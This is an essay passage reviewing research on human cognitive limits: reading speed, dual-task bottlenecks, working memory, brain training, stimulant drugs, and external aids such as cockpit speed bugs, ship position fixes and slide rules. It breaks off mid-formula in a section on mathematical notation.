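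Rayner, Slattery and Bélanger found in *Eye movements, the perceptual span, and reading speed* that people who read at about 330 words a minute used a somewhat larger region around each fixation than people who read at about 200. This wider view may be a result of reading skill, because the Association for Psychological Science's *So Much to Read, So Little Time* attributes the limit on how much readers take in at each fixation to language and thought as well as eyesight. Some courses claim to teach people to take in whole lines or paragraphs at a glance, but that paper recommends reading a lot to get faster, because familiar words take less time to process.

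Training can modestly increase reading speed. Klimovich, Tiffin-Richards and Richter (2023), in *Does speed-reading training work, and if so, why?*, gave 30 students a commercial speed-reading app, a course that made them more aware of how they read, or no training. Both trained groups ended up reading about 35 words a minute faster than the untrained group, with no detectable difference in comprehension. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of comprehension. The gain from the awareness course makes it doubtful that the app's eye exercises caused the app group's gain.

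When people are rushed, they read only a little faster and understand much less. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 39 people 90, 60 or 30 seconds with a text. Reading speed rose from 166 words a minute with 90 seconds to 192 with 30, while the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly fell from 83% to 59%. Some of that drop probably came from text they never reached, since a person reading 192 words a minute covers fewer than 100 words in 30 seconds.

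In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read short case descriptions at 202 words a minute and skimmed them for the gist at 471. They made fewer than half as many fixations when skimming, so the higher figure includes many words they never looked at directly. Rayner's review found that skimming works well for people who want only the main points, especially if they already know the subject.

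### The delay before a second response

The psychological refractory period is the delay in responding to the second of two signals that arrive close together. In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and the subject says whether it is high or low. A letter then appears, and the subject presses a key to identify it. If a full second separates the signals, the subject responds to the letter about as fast as they would without the tone. As the gap shrinks, they respond to the letter more slowly, even though the two tasks use different senses and muscles.

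The psychologist Harold Pashler attributes this to a central bottleneck. He divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out, and holds that only the choosing must be done for one task at a time. Suppose the three stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 400, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone.

1. At 100 milliseconds, the subject has recognised the tone and starts choosing a response to it.
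2. At 150, they have recognised the letter, but they are still choosing the response to the tone.
3. At 300, they finish that choice and start choosing the response to the letter.
4. At 500, they finish the second choice, and at 600 they have pressed the key.

The response to the letter therefore comes 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared, instead of 400. In general, if A, B and C are the durations of the three stages and G is the gap between the signals, the second response time is

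RT₂ = max(A₁ + B₁ − G, A₂) + B₂ + C₂

If the formula is right, a faint letter that takes 50 milliseconds longer to recognise should delay the response by 50 milliseconds when the gap is long. When the gap is short, the faintness should add no delay, because the subject would have spent that time waiting anyway. Making the response harder to choose, however, should add the same delay at every gap. Pashler and James Johnston found both patterns in 1989, which is strong evidence that the queue forms at the choice of response.

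A rival account holds that people can choose two responses at once by dividing a limited capacity between them. With an even split in the same example, the subject would still press the key for the letter at 600 milliseconds, but would finish choosing the response to the tone at 450 milliseconds instead of 300, making the first response 150 milliseconds later. Experimenters have sometimes found such a delay. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that subjects may hold back the first response to give both together. Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicœur, who worked out the sharing account in detail in 2003, treat the strict bottleneck as the special case in which one task gets all the capacity. The dispute matters less to a tool user than to a psychologist, because the two choices together take the same time on both accounts.

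Practice can greatly reduce the delay. In the 1990s, Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston trained six people for 36 sessions. The delay fell from 353 milliseconds to about 40, and for one person it disappeared. Further experiments with the same people suggested that the bottleneck remained and that practice had mainly shortened the choice in the first task. In the example, if each choice took 50 milliseconds instead of 200, the subject would finish the first at 150 milliseconds, just as they recognised the letter. They would never have to wait, although they could still make only one choice at a time. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that after five sessions some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no interference, and took this as evidence against a fixed bottleneck. Such results are hard to interpret, because when choices are very short, one rarely has to wait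 for the other.

More complex tasks can also combine well. In 1976 Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two students read stories while writing down dictated words. After weeks of practice, both students read at their normal speed and understood what they read. But neither task requires a choice at every instant, so the students may have been switching quickly between them. Skill at an everyday task doesn't always prevent interference from another task. Levy, Pashler and Boer found in 2006 that drivers in a simulator braked later when they had just had to respond to another signal.

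The most successful training repeats the same few signals and responses thousands of times. A person supervising several machines might get that kind of practice with a standard alarm, but is unlikely to get it with problems that differ each time.

### Seven items or four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back about seven items, and that bits are the wrong unit for this limit. He cited an experiment in which people could recall about nine binary digits, which is nine bits, or about five words from a list of a thousand, which is about 50 bits. Because the number of bits varied much more than the number of items, Miller measured memory in chunks.

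People can remember more of a telephone number by silently repeating it or splitting it into groups of three. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made such techniques difficult and concluded that most adults hold about four chunks, with a usual range of three to five. Seven is therefore probably too high an estimate of what people can hold without help.

One common test flashes several coloured squares for a fraction of a second. After about a second, one square reappears, and the viewer says whether its colour has changed. Suppose the viewer remembers K of the N squares, and when they don't remember the one that reappears, they guess "changed" with probability g. The proportion of real changes they report, H, and the proportion of unchanged squares they wrongly report as changed, F, are then

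H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the false-alarm rate (F) from the hit rate (H) removes the effect of guessing, so the estimated capacity for a display of N squares is K = N(H − F). For example, a viewer who sees eight squares, detects 65% of the changes and raises a false alarm on 20% of the unchanged squares has a capacity of 8 × (0.65 − 0.20), or 3.6 squares.

This calculation assumes that memory has a fixed number of slots, so the viewer either remembers a square or doesn't. In 2008 Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck tested this assumption by asking people to pick a remembered colour from a wheel. Beyond about three squares, people guessed at random more often, but when they did remember a colour, they were no less precise. Paul Bays and Masud Husain published contrary results the same year. In their experiments, precision fell steadily from the first item onwards, and people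 who attended to one item remembered it better and the others worse. These results suggest that memory is more like a resource that people can divide as they like.

Kirsten Adam, Edward Vogel and Edward Awh later asked people to report every item in a display from memory, in any order. With six items, the last three answers were mostly no better than guesses. This favours a limit on the number of items that can be remembered, though a resource theorist can answer that some items received too little of the resource to be useful. On either view, someone who tries to hold eight things in mind will lose some of them or remember them less exactly.

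### How chess masters remember a board

Expertise is the most effective known way around this limit. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. When the positions came from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master correctly replaced about 16, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three managed only a few. The master could recognise familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each as a single chunk. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

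Chase and Simon counted a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the start of a new chunk. By this measure the master's chunks were larger than the beginner's, and he also seemed to have more of them. But a hand can hold only a few chess pieces, so some of the pauses may have come from picking up more. To address this, Fernand Gobet and Gary Clarkson repeated the experiment in 2004 on both a computer and a physical board. Players usually replaced no more than three chunks, and on the computer the masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces. Expertise therefore makes chunks much larger but adds few, if any.

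Acquiring such chunks takes years. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a chess master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and the results with random boards show that these patterns help little with unfamiliar material. A good notation can also pack more into each chunk, and some training programmes try to increase the number of chunks a person can hold at once.

### Reading, supervising and comparing with a tool

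Reading speed limits how much of a tool's output a person can take in. At 238 words a minute, a 100,000-word report takes seven hours to read. Limited working memory contributes to this slowness. Bai and colleagues built a simulated reader whose eye movements and comprehension resembled those of people. When they removed its memory limit, it read faster, looked back less and scored far above human readers on the same texts.

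The bottleneck in choosing responses limits how many things a person can supervise in parallel. A delay of a third of a second matters to a driver but not to someone overseeing machines that run for hours. Longer decisions probably also have to be made one at a time, and if so, the resulting backlog matters more than the short delay. If ten machines each need a one-minute decision every five minutes, the person faces ten minutes of decisions every five minutes. They can therefore keep up with five machines at most, even if switching between them takes no time.

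Working memory limits how many alternatives a person can compare at once, and putting the information on a screen doesn't always solve the problem. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. People were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance, even though the graphs were in front of them. When the alternatives don't interact, a person can compare them two at a time. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four alternatives and 45 for ten.

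## Brain training and stimulant drugs

If training or a drug could double the number of items a person holds in mind, people would get more from the tools they already have. They could then improve the slow stage on which the argument for a cap depends. Researchers usually test whether training increases general capacity by looking for far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those a person trained on. Someone who practises recalling letters may only get better at that skill, but if they also get better at solving unfamiliar problems, their general capacity may have grown.

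### The n-back task and fluid intelligence

In the n-back task, a player follows a series of items and signals whenever one matches the item n places earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are B, F, B, Q, F, Q, the player should respond to the third and sixth letters, because each repeats the letter two places before it. The second F is not a match, because the first F came three places earlier. The player has to keep the last two letters in mind and drop the older one whenever a new one arrives. In the dual version, a voice reads the letters while a square moves around the screen, and the player also tracks the square's positions. A new letter and position come every three seconds, and the program raises n when the player does well.

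Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without using earlier knowledge. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that dual n-back practice increases it. Their volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Before and after the training, they took a test in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. They improved more than people who had not trained, and those who trained for longer gained more. Psychologists had largely believed that adults could not raise their fluid intelligence. Several companies later sold dual n-back programs.

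In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) pointed out that the 2008 result combined four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The experiments used two different intelligence tests, and the time allowed for one of them varied from 10 to 20 minutes. Two of the four experiments showed no significant gain in intelligence. The untrained volunteers also did nothing between the tests, so the trained group might have improved because they expected to or tried harder.

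Redick's team therefore compared three groups of young adults. Twenty-four did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 did 20 sessions of an equally demanding visual search task (finding an F among Es and Ts), and 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and perceptual speed before, during and after the training period. Both trained groups got better at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the tests.

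Nevertheless, ten of the 23 people in the n-back group who answered a survey said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One person in the n-back group reported being better at memorising orders at work.

Effect sizes allow a comparison between such experiments. The usual measure is

d = (gain of the trained group − gain of the comparison group)/SD

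where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores differ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a d of 0.2 corresponds to three IQ points. Jaeggi's 2008 experiments gave a d of about 0.68, or ten points. Redick's experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size, though it could have missed a gain of two or three points.

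Other teams also failed to find transfer. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a similar experiment in which people stayed better at the trained tasks for at least six months but did not improve on anything else. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, tested six weeks of online training. Their data favoured the hypothesis of no effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect.

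Adrian Owen and colleagues published the largest experiment in 2010 as *Putting brain training to the test*. Over six weeks, 11,430 people practised reasoning tasks, practised a broader mix of memory, attention and arithmetic tasks, or looked up answers to obscure questions online. They improved at what they practised, but the gains did not carry over even to closely related tests. Many sessions lasted only about ten minutes, so defenders of brain training could object that people trained too little. That objection doesn't apply to Redick's experiment, in which each person trained for at least ten hours.

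### Control groups and expectation

People usually do better the second time they take a test, even if they haven't trained in between. Researchers can subtract that improvement by using a passive control group, which does nothing between the tests. But trained volunteers also meet the experimenters repeatedly, put in hours of work and often expect to benefit. Unlike a passive group, an active control group, such as Redick's visual searchers, shares these experiences.

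In a meta-analysis that Redick's team cites, Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found that working memory training improved scores on nonverbal ability tests by 0.38 standard deviations in 12 comparisons with untreated control groups. But in 10 comparisons with treated control groups, the average improvement was 0.00.

In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tested the effect of expectation. They recruited one group with a flyer saying that brain training could raise intelligence and another with a flyer offering course credit. Both groups did the same hour of training. The first group improved on intelligence tests by the equivalent of five to ten IQ points, while the second did not improve. An hour of training is too short to plausibly increase capacity. But people who answer a flyer about raising intelligence may differ from those who answer one about credit, so expectation may not account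 for the whole difference.

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, found no difference in gains after an hour's training between people who think intelligence can grow and people who think it is fixed. This conflicts with Foroughi's result less than it seems to, because Liu's team told both groups what the study was about. Both may have expected to do better on the tests, whatever they believed about intelligence in general.

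*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a later meta-analysis of 87 publications by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme. It reports an effect of about 0.8 on tasks like the trained ones, 0.3 on other working memory tasks and less than 0.1 on measures related to intelligence. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, including ones on chess, music and video games. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, far transfer was zero.

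Jacky Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi, made the best statistical case for n-back in 2015. They pooled 20 studies and estimated a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Critics objected that passive control groups account for much of that gain. Even if the estimate is correct, three to four points is a modest improvement after weeks of practice.

### Why the gains stay with the practised task

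Practice produces large gains on the trained task partly because people find tricks that suit it. One of Redick's volunteers reached n = 10, which would be impossible for someone who held each item separately in a memory of about four chunks. The volunteer reported grouping the items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square, tricks that are of little use for a reasoning puzzle.

William Chase, Anders Ericsson and Steve Faloon documented a more dramatic case around 1980. After about 230 hours of practice, a student went from repeating back seven digits to repeating back 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became a mile run in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could recall only about six. He had learned to group digits into larger, better organised chunks, but his memory for other material had not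 improved.

Researchers hoped n-back would raise intelligence because people with a larger working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence. The two share about half of their variance. But training could improve the part of working memory unrelated to reasoning or, as with the student, improve performance on a memory task without enlarging memory. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues had people practise remembering items while doing another task. The participants improved on similar tasks with different materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence.

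Brain training doesn't seem to help its ordinary users either. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) analysed data from 60,222 people and found that users of such programs did no better than non-users on tests of memory, reasoning and verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who worry about their memory may be more likely to start training.

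### Speed training in the ACTIVE trial

The strongest evidence for lasting benefits comes from older adults. In 1998 and 1999, the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. Training consisted of up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. Of those who completed at least eight sessions, a randomly chosen group was offered up to four booster sessions about a year after the start and up to four more two years after that.

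The memory and reasoning groups learned strategies. The speed group practised identifying objects that appeared on a computer screen for shorter and shorter times. *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* explains that the first task was to say whether a car or a truck had appeared, and that a person's score was the shortest display time at which they were right three times in four. In harder tasks, participants had to divide their attention between several objects.

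Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group and 74% of the reasoning group had reliably improved in the ability they practised, compared with 26% of the memory group. The speed and reasoning gains were still detectable ten years later. People in all three trained groups also reported less difficulty with everyday activities such as managing money. The control group was passive, so expectation could have affected these self-reports.

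That explanation is less likely to account for results on driving. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a 2025 report of a trial of brain exercises, cites a 48% reduction in at-fault collisions after speed training. If that figure holds up, the benefits of training on a screen would have transferred to driving, though driving depends on the same quick, divided attention as the training.

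The investigators also found that, after ten years, the speed group's risk of dementia was 29% lower than the control group's, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, then followed 2,021 of the participants through their Medicare insurance records until 2019. A hazard ratio compares the rates of new diagnoses in two groups, so a ratio of 0.75 means a rate one quarter lower.

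| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
| Memory | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed, with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed, without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

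None of the three kinds of training made a significant difference overall. The headlines were about the subgroup that had speed training and boosters. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent objected that only people well enough to finish the first sessions could get boosters, whereas the control group included everyone. Leurent also noted that Coe's team compared six subgroups with the controls without adjusting for the number of tests. The confidence interval for the booster group implies a p-value of about 0.02, which is above the threshold of about 0.008 set by the simplest correction for six tests.

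The first objection is weaker than it looks, because better health among the finishers should also have helped those who finished speed training but got no boosters, and they did no better than the controls. The second lottery also allows a fair comparison within the speed group. People assigned to boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.81 compared with people who were eligible but not chosen, a borderline result with an interval of 0.66 to 1.00. Oddly, ten initial sessions had no apparent effect on dementia, while at most eight later ones had a large effect.

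Coe's team did not include the booster analysis in their preregistered plan, which they say was a mistake, although boosters were part of the trial from the start. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The result is promising enough to justify a new trial, but it does not establish that speed training prevents or delays dementia.

Other recent trials in older people found smaller effects or none. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), 103 healthy older adults used a commercial brain-training app or did an active control task for three months. The app users improved only at the games. *A digital intervention to protect cognitive health in older adults* (2026) describes a trial with about 11,500 people with some cognitive impairment. After a year, 44% of those who got a digital programme with human support met the criteria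 for mild cognitive impairment, compared with 48% of the control group. The control group had started at 62%, so its own improvement was more than three times the difference between the groups.

Slowing decline is different from raising a healthy adult's capacity. The ACTIVE participants were 74 on average when they started. Keeping their existing abilities for a few more years would be very valuable to them, but it would not show that a healthy 30-year-old could learn to hold eight chunks in mind instead of four.

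### Stimulants and modafinil

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. All three increase the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and attention. Students and office workers without these conditions also take them in the hope of thinking better.

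In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses of stimulants in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and by a little over 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12, and amphetamine had no significant effect. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (the planning and control of one's own actions).

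Modafinil is more useful to tired people. Repantis's team found that a single dose helped sleep-deprived people stay awake and preserved their memory and executive function. Repeated doses kept them awake during longer periods without sleep, but their thinking still deteriorated, and they may have become overconfident in it. A drug that lets someone work for 12 hours instead of eight can increase their daily output by up to half without raising the number of choices they can make in a minute.

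People are also poor judges of whether a stimulant has helped them. In 2013 Irena Ilieva and colleagues gave 46 healthy young adults amphetamine on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug produced little or no improvement on their tests, but the participants thought they had performed better on it.

### More effort on the knapsack problem

Most of these trials used short tests of memory or attention. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem, a harder task that resembles everyday planning. A person is given items with different weights and values, and tries to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £13, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £10 each. The first item has the most value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for another, so the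 best choice is the other two, worth £20 together. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets, so people need a method for choosing among them.

Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per visit in random order, and neither they nor the staff knew which they were taking. Ninety minutes after each dose, they attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

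Participants solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that proportion. On the drugs, though, their submitted knapsacks were worth slightly less on average. They also worked harder on methylphenidate, which added about 29 seconds per attempt, and dextroamphetamine, which added about 19. Both drugs led them to move six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. With all three drugs, each move added less value than on placebo. Participants' first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best solution, which suggests they searched less systematically.

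The overall average doesn't show that people whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. One possible reason, which *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* discusses, is that thinking works best at a moderate level of dopamine. A drug could then help someone who starts below that level and harm someone already near it. But Bowman's team tested only one dose of each drug, at the high end of normal medical use, in people who had never taken such drugs. A smaller dose might not have made the best performers worse.

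Taking longer can help in other tasks. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo before 15-minute games against a computer. Players on the drugs thought for longer and sometimes ran out of time, so their overall results were not significantly better. When the researchers adjusted for time, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo. The drugs may therefore improve motivation more than speed, by helping people persist with a problem they already know how to approach.

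### Electrical stimulation

Some researchers have tried to improve thinking by passing weak currents through the scalp. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled experiments in which healthy people received a single session of steady current, and found no reliable effect on cognition. Alternating current, which experimenters can tune to the brain's own rhythms, has had better results. Shrey Grover and colleagues combined 102 studies of it in 2023 and found small to moderate improvements in both healthy people and patients. The studies varied widely in the frequency they used and the brain area they targeted, so it is hard to predict which treatment would work for a new user.

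In 2025 George Zacharopoulos and colleagues stimulated the brains of young adults while they learned arithmetic over five days. Stimulation over the front of the brain mainly helped people with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal areas, who would otherwise have learned less. Stimulants also help most the people with the most room to improve.

### How large the gains are

Standard deviations measure a change against the differences between people, which can make a small change sound large. If the usual range of adult reading speeds, 175 to 300 words a minute, spans about four standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 31 words a minute. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations, the overall figure for methylphenidate, would take the average reader from 238 to about 245 words a minute, an increase of less than 3%. This only illustrates the scale, because the 0.21 figure doesn't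 come from tests of reading speed.

No one has yet shown that training, drugs or stimulation can double a general mental capacity in healthy adults. The evidence best supports improvement in a practised skill, small improvements in memory or attention, and partial recovery of abilities reduced by tiredness or age. The student who recalled 79 digits improved more than tenfold, but he did so by finding a better way to encode digits.

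## Writing, diagrams and instruments as aids to limited attention

The student who learned to recall 79 digits needed about 230 hours of practice. With a pencil, he could have written down 79 digits, or even 7,900, on the first day. A written list is an external representation, meaning a mark, diagram, display or object that holds information a person would otherwise have to remember. Such aids do not speed up the slow stage of human thinking, but they can greatly change how much of it a task requires.

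### Multiplying 347 by 286

The school method multiplies 347 by each digit of 286 and adds the three rows: 2,082 + 27,760 + 69,400 = 99,242. Someone doing this in their head has to remember the two original numbers, any finished rows, the digits of the current row and the digit they are carrying.

| Step | Original numbers to hold | Partial results to hold | Total in the head | Total on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
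| 347 × 6 = 2,082 | 2 | 2 (row so far, carry) | 4 | 1 (carry) |
| 347 × 80 = 27,760 | 2 | 3 (one finished row as well) | 5 | 1 |
| 347 × 200 = 69,400 | 2 | 4 (two finished rows as well) | 6 | 1 |
| Adding the rows | 0 | 5 (three rows, answer so far, carry) | 5 | 1 |

Six numbers are already more than the four or so chunks that most adults can hold, and few people store 27,760 as a single chunk. A better mental method is to add each small product to a running total as soon as it is calculated, giving 60,000, then 68,000, then 69,400 and so on. The person never has to hold more than four numbers at a time, but also has to remember which digits they have dealt with.

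Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications, done one after another, whether a person works on paper or in their head. Paper saves them from having to remember the partial results, which removes a common source of mistakes. In 1978 Graham Hitch found that people doing sums in their heads tended to forget partial results that they could not use or write down immediately. A written row also survives an interruption, so someone can answer the telephone between the second row and the third.

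### Replacing calculation with perception

Some aids do cut out mental steps. An airliner needs flaps and slats, panels that enlarge the wing, to fly safely at low speed. The lowest safe speed depends on how far the panels are extended and how much the aircraft weighs. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and pilot who had watched airline crews at work on more than 100 flights, describes how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of these speeds.

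The crew of an MD-80 slide four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of each airspeed dial to mark the speeds they need. At 122,000 pounds, the plane must fly at 227 knots or more with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps also at 15 degrees. It lands at 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. With the bugs in place, a pilot only has to see that the needle is getting close to a marker, rather than recall a speed, read the dial and compare the two numbers.

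Another marker, orange and about ten knots wide at its base, shows the target speed for the final approach. One pilot must call out any deviation of more than five knots. Instead of subtracting, the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the marker. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for a similar Boeing instrument did not give the width of the base, so pilots were using a feature that nobody had designed for the purpose.

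Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences that contain the same information. Sentences come in a sequence, while a diagram groups information by location, which shortens the search and lets the reader see some facts they would otherwise have to work out. For example, a list of the distances between ten towns has 45 entries. To find the nearest neighbour of one town, a reader has to pick out nine entries and compare them. On a map, they can look at the area around the town.

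People also move objects to make thinking easier. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the keystrokes of people playing Tetris. A piece with four orientations arrives in a random one, so a player who worked out where it should go before touching it would need 1.5 quarter turns on average, but players made more. Kirsh and Maglio call the extra turns epistemic actions, physical actions that people take to improve their own thinking rather than to get closer to the goal.

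Kirsh and Maglio's best-known explanation for why Tetris players rotate pieces on screen is that it is faster than rotating them mentally. A player can turn a piece by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, or about 300 including the time to choose the key. They estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds mentally, based on a pilot test in which three players judged whether two pieces matched. But those times include looking at both pieces and pressing a button. The plotted averages rise steadily with the angle between the pieces, from about 600 milliseconds at 0 degrees to 1,300 at 180. A quarter turn therefore added at most about 350 milliseconds, which is close to the time needed to choose the key and turn the piece on screen.

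The players' behaviour is better evidence. A new piece enters from the top of the screen mostly hidden, and turning it reveals its shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn a partly hidden piece if its visible part and its column left the shape uncertain. If the column identified the shape, they turned the piece no more often than an unambiguous one, although none reported noticing that pieces start in different columns. Turning a piece also spares the player from holding an image of it in mind. Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that players undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra moves were mistakes.

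### Making an error visible

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied how sailors steer large US Navy ships in and out of port. The book is a founding text of distributed cognition, the view that people and artefacts sometimes form one cognitive system, which researchers should study as a whole. Near land, up to ten people fix the ship's position about every three minutes, according to a set of reviews of the book (Keller and Bazerman, 1996, *Review Symposium*).

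1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three known landmarks and read their compass bearings from a scale.
2. They report the bearings by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines meet.

Two lines would be enough to give a position, but they cross somewhere even if one is wrong, so the plotter would not notice the error. Three lines usually form a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is wrong. For a landmark three nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 100 metres, which the plotter could easily miss. An error of ten degrees, which a misread digit might cause, moves it by nearly a kilometre. The check can fail because two wrong bearings can happen to cross near the third line and form a small triangle in the wrong place.

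Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that the teams made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them before the errors left the team. That count would not include an error that both the sailors and the researchers missed. The triangle was only one safeguard. Another was that sailors start with the simplest jobs and move up, so whoever notices a bad bearing has usually taken bearings too and can guess what went wrong. The sailors who take the bearings are in a worse position to notice errors. They often treat a bearing as three digits to read out rather than as a direction, and so pass on readings that could not be right. Seifert and Hutchins suggest putting a full 360-degree display on the compass to remind them that a bearing is a direction.

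### Computing in advance

The speeds for the MD-80 come from a booklet with one card for each 2,000 pounds of weight. Someone worked them out long before the flight, and the crew find them by matching the weight on a display to the one on a card. The crew set the bugs 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do, and use them later, when they are busy. Computing in advance can therefore move work from a busy time to a quiet one, as well as from the user to a specialist.

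Fixing a ship's position every three minutes also simplifies the navigator's arithmetic. If the ship covers 1,600 yards between fixes, the navigator drops two zeros to get its speed, 16 knots. This works because an hour has 20 three-minute periods and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so dropping two zeros replaces multiplying by 20 and dividing by 2,000. A nautical mile is closer to 2,025 yards, which makes the true speed 15.8 knots, but the estimate is close enough for steering.

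John Napier spent some twenty years on the tables of logarithms that he published in 1614. They let everyone else replace multiplication with addition, because

log(a × b) = log a + log b

A slide rule lets a user add logarithms by moving a scale. Each number is marked at a distance from the start of the scale proportional to its logarithm, so the user multiplies by laying one length after another. On a scale 25 centimetres long, 3.47 is 13.5 centimetres from the start and 2.86 is 11.4. Together they come to 24.9 centimetres, where the scale reads about 9.92.

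Fourmilab's *Slide Rule* explains that a slide rule gives two to three significant figures and leaves the decimal point to the user, who usually places it by instinct. For 347 × 286, which is 99,242, the user reads 9.92 and has to decide that it stands for 99,200. A rough estimate is enough, since 300 × 300 is 90,000. Tables and cards have a different weakness, which is that they cover only the cases their makers expected.

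### Notation as compression

A good notation lets a person write the same quantity with fewer symbols. In tally marks, 347 takes 347 strokes. Adding symbols for ten and a hundred reduces this to 14 symbols (three hundreds, four tens and seven ones). Modern numerals need only three digits, because a digit's position shows whether it counts hundreds, tens or ones. The reader has to know this rule, since it isn't written on the page. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) therefore treats a number system as a representation partly in the environment and partly in the mind.

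Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that nested definitions do for mathematics what place notation does for numbers. They tested this on Mathlib, a library of about 500,000 definitions and theorems in the language of the proof checker Lean. For each entry they measured three things. Its depth is the number of layers of definitions beneath it. Its written length is the number of tokens, or units of code, in the entry itself. Its expanded length is the number of basic terms left after replacing every reference with what it refers to, then doing the same to the result until no references remain:

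L(u) = Σ wᵢ L(vᵢ)

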